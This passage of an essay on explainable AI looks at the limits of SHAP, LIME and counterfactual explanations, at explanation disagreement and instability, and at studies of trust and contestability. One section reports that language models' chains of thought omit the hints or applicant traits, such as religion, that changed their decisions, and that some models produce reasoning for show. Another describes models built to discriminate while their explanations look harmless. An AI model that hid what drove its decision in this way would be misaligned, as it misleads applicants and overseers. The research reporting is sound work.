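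The negative results hold even when the deployer is honest and computes each explanation exactly. If one explanation of a given kind is uninformative, so is any finite number of them (for anchors, as long as the rules don't overlap).

However, the criterion is very strict. Suppose an anchor for a refusal has a precision of 95%. Among 20 randomly chosen people who satisfy its rule, we should expect about 19 refusals. Under the theorem, this anchor is still uninformative about unrestricted trees, because a tree could approve all 20 and refuse almost everyone else who satisfies the rule. Günther and colleagues require certainty and leave very probable conclusions to future work. An anchor that fails their test can therefore still be useful evidence.

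The criterion is also lenient because an explanation passes if it excludes any pattern at all. A credit model made of 300 trees, each six levels deep, can be rewritten as a single tree of at most 1,800 levels. Its depth is limited, so SHAP counts as informative. But the proof relies on a sample with more people than the tree could have leaves, which could be as many as 2<sup>1800</sup>. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary for a useful explanation but "by no means sufficient", and their theorems don't measure how much an explanation reveals.

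The refused applicant with a low income and a missed payment shows what can be missing. SHAP gave her −0.175 for income and −0.125 for the missed payment. The lender's original model, A, produces those numbers, but so would a different model, B:

| Income | Missed payment | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Normal | Yes | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Low | No | 0.60 | 0.45 |
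| Low | Yes | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With only four kinds of applicant, the attributions do show that a missed payment alone leaves a score 0.05 higher than a low income alone. But she can't tell from them whether she is dealing with model A, under which a normal income would get her the loan, or model B, under which she would be refused again.

### Methods that disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal in which one method showed that a bankruptcy had counted towards refusing the loan, while another showed that it had counted towards granting it.

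The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on models for four datasets. Their simplest measure is the share of top features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

A stricter version counts a feature only if both methods also give it the same rank. For a neural network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 on this stricter measure. For a network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, meaning that features one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. LIME and SHAP agreed much more closely on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The methods disagreed about as much on neural networks as on logistic regression, or more, which fits the theorems.

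Explanations can disagree without any of them being false. Under model A, SHAP attributes the decision to both of the applicant's problems, while the counterfactual includes only her income. Both are correct answers to different questions, but somebody has to choose which one to give. When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86% of the responses showed that they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

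A deployer that wants to avoid a challenge can deliberately choose an explanation that makes one less likely. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) explained one person's result from one boosted-tree model in four ways. SHAP gave a large weight to the first of the 12 features, while DiCE, a counterfactual method that can also produce attributions, gave its largest weight to the ninth. In a German loan dataset with 20 features, a common type of black-box model had more than 100 counterfactuals for each applicant.

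The deployer also picks SHAP's comparison group. In the invented logistic model, an income of 30,000 added 0.6 to the applicant's log-odds of default when the group's average income was 50,000. If the group's average is 25,000, the same income contributes −0.03 × (30 − 25) = −0.15, so it appears to help her. Each number is correct for its comparison group, and she would have no reason to suspect that the lender had chosen between them.

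### Explanations that change when they shouldn't

Most versions of SHAP rely on random samples, so running the program again can change its explanation of the same decision. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran it five times for each person with the same model and the same file. In one example, the top three reasons for a refusal were the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan in one run, but savings, the checking account and credit history in another.

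How often the top-ranked feature changes between runs depends on the data. For a neural network on a small German credit dataset, the feature with the highest average importance ranked first in about 96–97% of runs. For the same type of network on a larger credit dataset, the top feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons, and a better sampling method only reduced this to 32.0%. A measure based on the size of the attributions barely reflected these changes, because a small change can reorder features with similar attributions.

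Another technique replaces the comparison group with a few typical cases. This made the results much more stable, but on the larger dataset the top three features usually differed substantially from the intended ones, which are calculated with the full group. Lenders that use boosted trees can avoid some of the randomness with Tree SHAP, which doesn't have to sample subsets of features, but its results can still depend on the comparison group.

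Tiny changes to a person's file can also alter an explanation. In 2018 David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola argued that similar cases should receive similar explanations. Their measure of instability is roughly

max<sub>x′ near x</sub> ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where E(x) is the explanation for person x, and x′ is someone with nearly the same features. A large value means that a small difference between two people can produce a large difference between their explanations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) recounts that common methods did poorly on such measures. It also describes experiments in which ordinary data preparation, such as grouping ages into bands, shifted SHAP's ranking of features even though the trained model stayed the same.

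*Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) tested explanations of neural networks on data that included HELOC, the loan dataset from FICO's competition. LIME and SHAP averaged below 0.50 for robustness, the paper's threshold for high instability, and the paper left both out of its method for combining explanations. DeepLIFT, which uses a network's internals, scored much higher.

Leonelli argues that instability is unavoidable when a simple approximation stands in for a complex function, and that explanations which vary arbitrarily between similar cases are worse than none. But some variation may accurately reflect the model's behavior. If a model treats two nearly identical applicants differently, faithful explanations should differ as well, and smoothing them would hide a defect in the model. An unstable explanation is therefore a reason to examine both the explanation method and the model.

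### Models built to look harmless

LIME and SHAP analyze a model by testing it on made-up people. SHAP, for example, combines part of an applicant's file with parts of other people's, which can produce a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that exploited this by discriminating only when a file looked real. According to *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, "benign-looking" explanations can conceal a model's bias.

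Günther and colleagues show that the same weakness matters even when nobody is cheating. They consider data in which two features always have the same value, so no real person has a mismatched pair. SHAP still depends on the model's outputs for mismatched pairs. Two models can therefore have different SHAP explanations even if their outputs match for every real person, or the same explanation even if their outputs for real people differ.

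They also cite 2024 work by Sharma and colleagues, who developed models together with their explanations so that the explanations always looked harmless. This shows that a deployer could do the same, but it is not evidence that any lender has. Outsiders would struggle to catch a lender that did. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and that anyone with enough access to check more would do better to test the decisions directly.

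A counterfactual is harder to fake in this way. If the model approves a made-up file with an income of €45,000, it must approve a real applicant with an identical file, as long as the lender keeps the same model and threshold. But the lender can still choose a convenient counterfactual from the hundred or so available and leave out one that mentions race.

### What language models write about their own answers

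Many language models write a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A deployer could present this text as an explanation at almost no extra cost. The theorems cover only data in tables, so the evidence about chains of thought comes from experiments.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether such reasoning reveals what influenced an answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that pointed to one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so detail was not a sign that the reasoning was complete.

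Young ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently better. The type of hint also mattered:

- When the hint claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, the reasoning acknowledged it in 79.4% of cases.
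- When the hint was a professor's opinion, the figure was 53.9%.
- When the hint was that the model had given the same answer before, it was 35.5%.

How often models acknowledge hints depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 did so 74.8% of the time in Young's study, almost twice its earlier rate. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the new test defined acknowledgement more broadly. Classifying the same texts differently raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Even so, every model sometimes failed to mention the hint that had changed its answer.

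Applicants would be worse informed than these figures suggest, because they would normally see only the final answer, not the reasoning. In a rougher keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The model may also reach its decision before it writes out its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes research on models' internal activations that found some models settled on an answer early and then kept producing reasoning for show.

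*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested decisions much closer to those that affect applicants. Seven language models judged 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. Another program suggested facts that might sway the decisions and wrote two versions of each application that differed in one such fact. The researchers flagged a fact if it shifted decisions by more than chance would explain and the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the responses where the decision flipped.

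Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. Its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when it refused one, and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when it approved the other. A refusal letter based on such reasoning could contain only true statements about debt and still omit the fact that changed the decision.

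Five of the seven models favoured women in hiring without citing gender, and three favoured loan applicants who seemed proficient in English. Most of these effects were between two and six percentage points. The altered applications may sometimes have differed in more than the intended fact, although a quality check removed 42% of the candidate facts for such reasons. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, their method caught 85% of the biases. All seven models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

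*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to judging a model's reasoning by whether it mentions a hint. A model may mention a hint only while checking its final answer, without having relied on it, and its reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair criticism of the percentages, because an incomplete account can still be accurate in what it includes. But if the omitted fact changed the decision, an applicant needs to know about it. Young also cites an argument that written reasoning can help people monitor a model even when it is not fully faithful. That is a good reason for developers to read the reasoning, but it does not justify a lender sending it to an applicant as the explanation of her refusal.

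### Using explanations more carefully

Defenders can accept most of this evidence and still find after-the-fact explanations useful. Developers, for example, can treat them as leads. Ribeiro and colleagues could check LIME's lead about the word "Posting" by counting how often it appeared in each group of posts. A wrong lead wastes some of the developer's time. Günther and colleagues and Bordt and colleagues agree that explanations can help find errors, though neither paper tests how much. But an applicant usually can't run the model again and may spend a year acting on a false lead.

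Deployers could also attach guarantees to their explanations. Suppose a counterfactual applicant scores 0.65, the threshold is 0.62, and the lender can guarantee that the score never changes by more than 0.01 for each thousand euros of income. An otherwise identical applicant whose income is within €3,000 of the counterfactual's is then certain to be approved. Günther and colleagues prove that such a limit makes counterfactuals informative if the lender also discloses the counterfactual's score. A lender could instead build its model so that a higher income never lowers the score. The applicant would then know that €46,000 is enough if €45,000 is.

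Such guarantees suggest a compromise between Rudin and her opponents. A neural network whose output changes only gradually may still be far too complex to read, but explanations of it can support limited conclusions about similar people. The lender would have to prove a limit on how quickly the output changes, and an independent party would have to check the proof, because no one can tell from the explanation whether the limit holds. Restricting the model might also reduce accuracy, as choosing a readable one sometimes does.

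*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes another approach, in which developers train a model so that explanation methods disagree less about it. Deployers would then have less room to pick a convenient method. But two methods can agree and both mislead, particularly if they rely on the same made-up people, so agreement doesn't guarantee that either method describes the model correctly.

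Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much the results vary. This can be slow, since a single run for 9,000 people took about 24 hours on one graphics processor in their largest test. But a lender would need only a few runs for each refused applicant. If the leading reason kept changing, the lender would know not to present any single reason as the main one.

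## Do explanations create trust that is deserved?

Even an explanation that describes a model correctly can leave people trusting a system that is often wrong, and an incorrect explanation can sometimes lead them to a better decision. Supporters of explainable AI hope that explanations will raise trust in reliable systems and lower it in unreliable ones. Researchers can't find out whether this happens just by asking people how much they trust a system.

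Stated trust is the trust people report, usually on a questionnaire. Reliance is how often they follow the system's advice. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and warn that people may report high trust in a system only because it agrees with them, and may have to rely on one they don't trust.

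Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications with a system that gives the right recommendation in 80 of them. The bank then adds explanations, with these invented results:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows correct advice (80 cases) | 60 | 72 |
| Follows wrong advice (20 cases) | 8 | 16 |
| Correct decisions overall | 72 | 76 |

Her reliance rises from 68 cases to 88, and she would probably say that she trusts the system more. She also makes four more correct decisions, because the system is usually right. But she has become much worse at telling good advice from bad. She used to follow 75% of the correct advice and 40% of the wrong advice, and now she follows 90% and 80%. She would make 80 correct decisions if she approved every recommendation without reading it, but then the bank would have little need for her review.

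Researchers can also mistake agreement for influence. If the officer agrees with the system's refusal of an applicant, she may have already meant to refuse. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants therefore gave their own answer before they saw the advice. This let researchers count how often people gave up a wrong answer for correct advice, and how often they kept a right answer when the advice was wrong.

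### What the pooled studies show

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024 and found an average correlation of 0.196 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. Explainability therefore accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust (0.196 squared).

The studies varied a good deal. About 78% of the variation in their results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Atf and Lewis put the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, which implies that about 95% of them lie within

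0.196 ± 1.96 × √0.009 = 0.196 ± 0.186

Atf and Lewis report that the correlation between explainability and trust ranges from almost zero in some settings to nearly 0.4 in others. They don't test what causes this spread, so deployers can't use their analysis to decide which explanations to use or for whom.

The average is also hard to interpret. People who already trust a system may rate it as easier to understand, so the correlation doesn't prove that explanations cause trust. Two-thirds of the studies measured trust mainly by questionnaire. Atf and Lewis also deliberately included both "trust enforcement", which comes from showing people selected facts, and "trust empowerment", which comes from giving people everything relevant and letting them decide. A bank could therefore contribute to the positive correlation whether it described only its system's strengths or was open about its faults.

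Trust can also come from sources other than explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents used a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. Detailed breakdowns of the calculation hardly affected the residents' trust, which came largely from their belief that researchers, rather than a for-profit company, had built the tool.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, looked at decisions instead of attitudes. He combined 33 studies in which people chose between options and researchers knew the right answer. The effect measure is the standardised mean difference:

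SMD = (average accuracy with explained advice − average accuracy in the comparison group) / standard deviation

In two comparisons by Haag, nearly all of the benefit of explained AI advice came from the advice. People who received advice with an explanation did better than people who received no help by 0.52 standard deviations (4,589 participants), but better than people who received the same kind of advice without an explanation by only 0.09 (7,706 participants). If accuracy in an experiment has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, these are gains of about 8 points and 1.4 points.

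Even the 1.4 points may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which is higher when, for example, researchers don't describe how they assigned people to groups or when they report results selectively. The effect of adding explanations was 0.28 in the studies at high risk, 0.11 in the middle group and 0.05 in those at low risk, where chance could easily account for it. Without the high-risk studies, the average effect fell to 0.07, with a margin of error that included zero.

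The type of explanation made no clear difference. Attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples of similar cases 0.07, and counterfactuals (a group in which Haag included anchors) −0.02, but these differences could be due to chance. Haag left out experiments that gave explanations only after the task, so his figures don't cover what staff might learn from studying explanations over months.

### More confident and no more accurate

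Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 people up to 16 visual puzzles each, where the task was to find the missing piece of a pattern, and paid them more for correct answers. Participants first answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could change their answer after each of these two steps. The explanation was either a paragraph written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced a different model.

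| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by almost 13 points without making them more confident. After they saw the explanation, their confidence rose while their accuracy stayed about the same. This is consistent with undeserved trust, but the experiment was small. It also had no group that took a third look at the puzzle without an explanation, so some of the extra confidence may have come from thinking for longer.

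In two larger experiments, Cohen and colleagues compared different kinds of support. They picked questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten, which means that a participant's accuracy depends on two habits:

accuracy = 0.6 × (share of correct advice followed) + 0.4 × (share of wrong advice put right)

To put wrong advice right, a participant had to reject the AI's answer and also find the correct one. One experiment used the same kind of visual puzzles, with 100 people in five groups. The other used logic questions from the American law school admission test, with 80 people in four groups. The table gives the results for six of the groups:

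| Task | Support | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice put right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Answer and AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles | Answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic | Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic | Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic | Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
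| Logic | Answer and AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the puzzles, people with no help got 24.6% right, and every form of AI support more than doubled that. The differences between the forms of support could have been due to chance. On the logic questions, the AI's explanations made a large difference. People who read them followed more of the AI's good advice, corrected more of its bad advice, and were the only group to beat its own score of 60%.

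Cohen and colleagues conclude that support has to suit the task. The likely reason is that a reader can check a written argument about a logic question step by step against the text, but after reading a paragraph about a visual pattern, she still has to find the pattern herself. Even in the best group, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected. The logic experiment had no group that worked without AI, so it doesn't show how many questions people could have solved alone. Its results do show that explanations can be very useful on some tasks even when their average effect across tasks is as small as the one Haag found.

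### Explaining only when trust is low

If explanations make people lean towards the advice, they should help most when people are too sceptical. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this idea on laypeople answering science questions and on doctors diagnosing patients from lists of symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they gave an initial answer, saw the AI's advice and its confidence, gave a final answer, learned which answer was right and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

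Doctors' trust in the AI affected how they treated both its good and bad advice. When they disagreed with the AI at first, they later accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason showed some participants a short argument for the AI's answer only when their trust was 4 or lower. In those moments, across three versions of the experiment, these participants rejected correct advice 13–31% less often than people who never saw explanations, and their final accuracy was 10–19% higher. People who saw an argument every time did not gain as much, and the doctors among them became less accurate. The researchers suspect that people who constantly saw explanations saw many misleading ones and stopped believing any of them.

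When trust was above 8, the researchers instead gave reasons why the AI might be wrong. This reduced over-reliance by 10–23% and raised accuracy by 8–20%. Among the laypeople, a forced ten-second pause before the final answer also reduced over-reliance when trust was high, which suggests that haste is part of the problem.

The explanations in this experiment could not have been faithful, because the AI had no reasoning to describe. It was a simulation that picked its answers by a weighted random draw, and another program, GPT-4o, wrote an argument for whichever answer came up. The arguments helped because they gave people facts about the science or the patient that they could weigh for themselves. A doctor can use such an argument without needing to know how the AI reached its answer, but a refused borrower wants to know what the lender's model did with her file, and a plausible argument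 for refusing someone like her would not tell her that.

A deployer would find this method hard to copy. It requires knowing how much each user trusts the system at any moment, and when Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer this from people's behaviour, their estimates weren't accurate enough. Participants also learned the right answer after every problem, whereas a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. A company selling an AI system may also be reluctant to argue against its own product when customers trust it most.

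### Making it cheaper to check

Raees and Papangelis describe research suggesting that people weigh the effort of thinking about advice against what they stand to gain. They are less likely to over-rely on AI when a mistake would be embarrassing, as in an email to their boss, than when they are rating the mood of a tweet. A simple version of this calculation is that a person checks the advice if

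q × d × L > c

Someone who receives automated advice will check it if qdL > c, where q is how likely she thinks the advice is to be wrong, d is the chance that checking would catch the mistake, L is the cost of the mistake and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a loan officer thinks one recommendation in ten is wrong, a check would catch half of the mistakes, and each mistake costs €1,000. Checking is then worth €50 to her, so she checks if it takes €30 of her time.

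A fluent explanation can persuade her that only one recommendation in twenty is wrong. Checking is then worth €25 to her, less than it costs her, so she stops, even if the system makes as many mistakes as before. But if the explanation also points to the one payslip on which the recommendation depends, and this cuts the cost of checking to €10, she will check despite being reassured. The same explanation can have both effects, so whether over-reliance rises or falls depends on which is stronger.

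In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied both explanations and checking in an experiment with 208 people. Each participant saw eight factual claims with an AI's verdict on whether each was true, and chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and a third got no real explanation. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on.

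| | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct verdicts | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

People with explanations opened the evidence less often, as the calculation above would predict if explanations reassured them. Yet they accepted about as many wrong verdicts as everyone else, and the small differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. Explanations also did not change how much people said they trusted the AI. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, and those who trusted it less tended to use the evidence.

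Warren and colleagues think people judged the verdicts well because they had access to the evidence. That may be right, since some participants said they had spotted errors by comparing an explanation with the documents. But every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without it. The documents were also unusually easy to consult. In earlier studies, which offered links to outside sources, people followed them only 10–28% of the time.

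For a loan officer, the equivalent would be a link from each stated reason to the record behind it. A bank could provide this cheaply, and it works even if the explanation is poor, because she has cause to doubt any reason that doesn't match the record.

In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, explanations based on features or examples had no clear effect on appropriate reliance. Most methods that improved it made people think for themselves, for instance by having them commit to an answer first or by giving them a second opinion. Deductive explanations also helped, which fits the results for the logic questions. The evidence for each of these methods comes from only one or two experiments.

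### What explanations do for the people being judged

Almost all of these experiments test people who use advice. Few of those people resemble the staff who use such systems at work, since 20 of the 22 experiments in the review used laypeople. Researchers who study the people affected by decisions usually ask whether they think a system is fair, whether they trust it and whether they would choose to deal with it.

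Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, put that last question to 1,919 Americans who were looking for work. Each saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and picked the one they would rather have judge them. The researchers varied the features of each system at random and independently, so they could work out how much each feature raised the chance that people would pick a system:

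| Feature | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the decision, with AI help | 27.2 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation from the start, on request | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Applicants want explanations, though less than they want accuracy or a human decision-maker. The value they placed on an explanation changed by less than five points between the most and least accurate systems, and the same was true of appeals, audits and the option of a human evaluation. This suggests that applicants don't want explanations only for catching mistakes, since they would then value them more in a system that makes more mistakes.

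Wang and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that people value procedure partly for its own sake, because it shows respect. This supports philosophers such as Behrends and colleagues, who think that self-advocacy is only part of why procedure matters. But the experiment can't rule out other readings. People may have doubted that an appeal would work in a system full of errors, or may have assumed that a firm offering one was more careful than its error rate suggested. The experiment is a weaker test of explanations, because an explanation doesn't reverse a decision by itself. Participants could also imagine any "meaningful explanation" they liked, including a true one.

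Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, gave people actual reasons to react to. They showed 4,250 Germans three letters in which a public authority turned somebody down: an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place and a student applying for a master's degree. The letters came either from an official or from an automated system. Some gave no reasons. The rest gave one of four kinds, which raised ratings of fairness on a seven-point scale by these amounts:

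| Reason in the letter | Official decides | System decides |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations", with no details | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The rule and why this person failed it | +0.82 | +1.22 |
| The rule and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |

When given no reasons, people rated the automated decisions more than half a point less fair than the human ones. Reasons about the individual case reduced this gap to about 0.2 points. The counterfactual explanation did about as well as the ordinary causal one overall, but for the daycare decision people preferred the causal explanation, that the centres were full, to the counterfactual one, that the mother should have considered centres further away.

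The most worrying result is that an empty reason still made the refusal seem fairer. It said that the authority had followed the regulations, which gave people no information they could use. In the university case, when an official decided, it worked about as well as the individual reasons. People do respond to content, since in general they gave much higher ratings to reasons about the case. But a deployer that wanted only to avoid complaints could get part of the benefit without giving a useful reason.

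Henning and Langenbach did not vary whether the refusals were correct, so their results can't show whether reasons made people better at recognising a wrong refusal. Their participants were also judging a stranger's refusal, and someone who has just lost a daycare place may be less impressed by a well-written letter.

Other experiments mostly agree that explanations improve people's opinion of a system:

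- A Dutch team built a mock version of a recommender system that the police really use and tested it on 717 people. As *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* reports, any explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation.
- Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, found that explaining a decision affected trust more than giving people access to the algorithm. Part of the effect carried over to the human decision-maker.
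- Mireia Yurrita and colleagues put people in the position of loan applicants in 2023. According to *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024), explanations and the ability to contest a decision both affected how fair people thought it was, while human oversight made little difference.

The last result seems to conflict with the job seekers' strong preference for a human. Wang and colleagues suggest that the human's role explains the difference, since their participants were choosing who would decide, while the loan applicants were told only that someone was supervising. The effects of explanation also depend on the setting. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* tested two scenarios, a refused visa and suspected welfare fraud, and the effects were more robust in one than in the other.

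Older research is a reason to be careful with all of these ratings. Wang and colleagues cite experiments from before the current wave of AI in which people thought a procedure fairer if they had a chance to speak, even when it was too late to change the decision. Being heard may well matter morally, but these results mean that a sense of fairness is weak evidence that a system has treated somebody correctly. An institution that measures its success by such ratings could score well while using a system that makes serious mistakes.

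### Trust in institutions over the years

The thesis that opaque systems undermine trust concerns whether people keep trusting the banks, employers and public offices that use them. Few of these experiments come close to testing that. Most take place in one sitting, and participants lose nothing if the imaginary bank or ministry is wrong.

A borrower who improves her finances as the letter advised, and is refused again, learns something about the lender that no participant in a one-off survey could. She may tell her friends, or read that other customers had the same experience. So an explanation that raised her trust at first could lower it over two years, while a blunt letter followed by a quick correction could lower it at first and raise it later. The closest evidence is from Srinivasan and Thomason's participants, whose trust rose and fell as they saw the AI succeed and fail. But they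 worked through 30 problems in a single session with immediate feedback, and they were free to ignore the AI. Raees and Papangelis confirm that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time.

People's actions are not a reliable sign of trust either. Wang and colleagues asked job seekers whether they thought AI hiring was legitimate and whether they intended to apply to firms that used it. On a five-point scale, perceived legitimacy averaged 2.85 and intention to apply averaged 3.24. About 8% doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still planned to apply. An employer could therefore see no fall in applications while applicants lost faith in its selection process. The gap between belief and action may be wider where people have no alternative, as with a welfare office.

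A better study would follow the same people through several real decisions by the same institutions. Some offices would explain their decisions and others would not, and independent reviewers would check how often each office was wrong. If explanations create deserved trust, people who receive them should come to trust the accurate offices more and the inaccurate ones less. If trust rises equally in both, the explanations are only improving the institutions' image.

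## Does an explanation let a person challenge a decision?

An applicant who thinks a lender wrongly refused her can try to get a better decision next time or to have the refusal reversed. Huang and Grote call the first aim recourse and the second contestation, and they distinguish both from justifying the use of the model as a whole.

A person seeking recourse assumes that the decision was right and asks what she should change about herself, while a person contesting a decision assumes that the lender made a mistake. Contesting puts her in conflict with the lender, which may lose her trust or have to compensate her if she finds the mistake. The lender therefore has a motive to choose explanations that don't reveal the mistake.

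Huang and Grote distinguish the information a person needs to trigger a review of a decision from the information she needs to overturn it. They count a decision as contestable if she can get enough information to trigger a review by showing a serious possibility of error.

### A correct explanation of a false record

The invented applicant with a low income and a missed payment scored 0.40, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.62. Suppose her income is actually normal and a clerk entered it wrongly. Her correct score is 0.65, so she should get the loan under the lender's rule. SHAP still attributes −0.175 to low income and −0.125 to the missed payment, and the counterfactual is that a normal income would have got her the loan. Both explanations correctly describe what the model did with her file, but neither shows that the file is wrong.

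She may notice the error anyway, because she knows what she earns. Huang and Grote give the similar example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records wrongly show her debts as too high for her income. If the bank tells her what ratio of debt to income would have been low enough, she can work out that hers is already lower.

But this depends on the bank happening to mention the false fact. Suppose instead that the applicant's income really is low, the missed payment belongs to somebody else, and the threshold is 0.58. Removing the missed payment would raise her score to 0.60, which is enough. A normal income would also be enough, so the bank's letter could mention only her income, which would give her no reason to check her payment history.

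Huang and Grote propose a solution that requires no explanation technique: show people the record, ask whether it is correct, and run the application again if it isn't.

### Errors that a counterfactual can expose

Counterfactuals are more useful against discrimination. Suppose an employer rejects a man called Kenji, and the smallest change that would have got him the job is one more year of experience, but he would also have got it if he were white. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even though it isn't the smallest change. But he will learn of it only if somebody checks. Methods designed for recourse look for things a person can change, and people can rarely change the features that employers are forbidden to consider, so a counterfactual chosen for recourse will seldom help anyone contest a decision.

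Checking one forbidden feature at a time can also miss discrimination. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if she were a white woman or a man who isn't white, but accept her if she were a white man. Testing every combination of changes to k yes-or-no features takes 2<sup>k</sup> − 1 checks, or 31 for five features.

Employers rejected Kyle Behm after he took personality tests. Even with a counterfactual explanation that a better test score would have got him an interview, he would still have had to show that his bipolar disorder lowered the score and that it didn't affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point. An applicant without such reports might receive the same explanation and be unable to use it.

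A model can also apply a sensible pattern to someone it doesn't fit. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that it would not have done so if he weren't vegan. The pattern is reasonable in general, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, and people with this blood disorder tend to have too much iron. If he knows enough about nutrition and his illness to see the flaw, the counterfactual helps him argue that he is one of the few people the model gets wrong, but most people in his position would need an expert to see it.

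### Wrong about her, or wrong about someone like her

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, consider the higher standard. They ask what evidence should make a decision-maker reverse a decision, and start by separating the actual decision from two versions of the correct one. For a loan, these are:

- correct by the outcome: approve if y = 1
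- correct given the features: approve if p(x) > τ
- the actual decision: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

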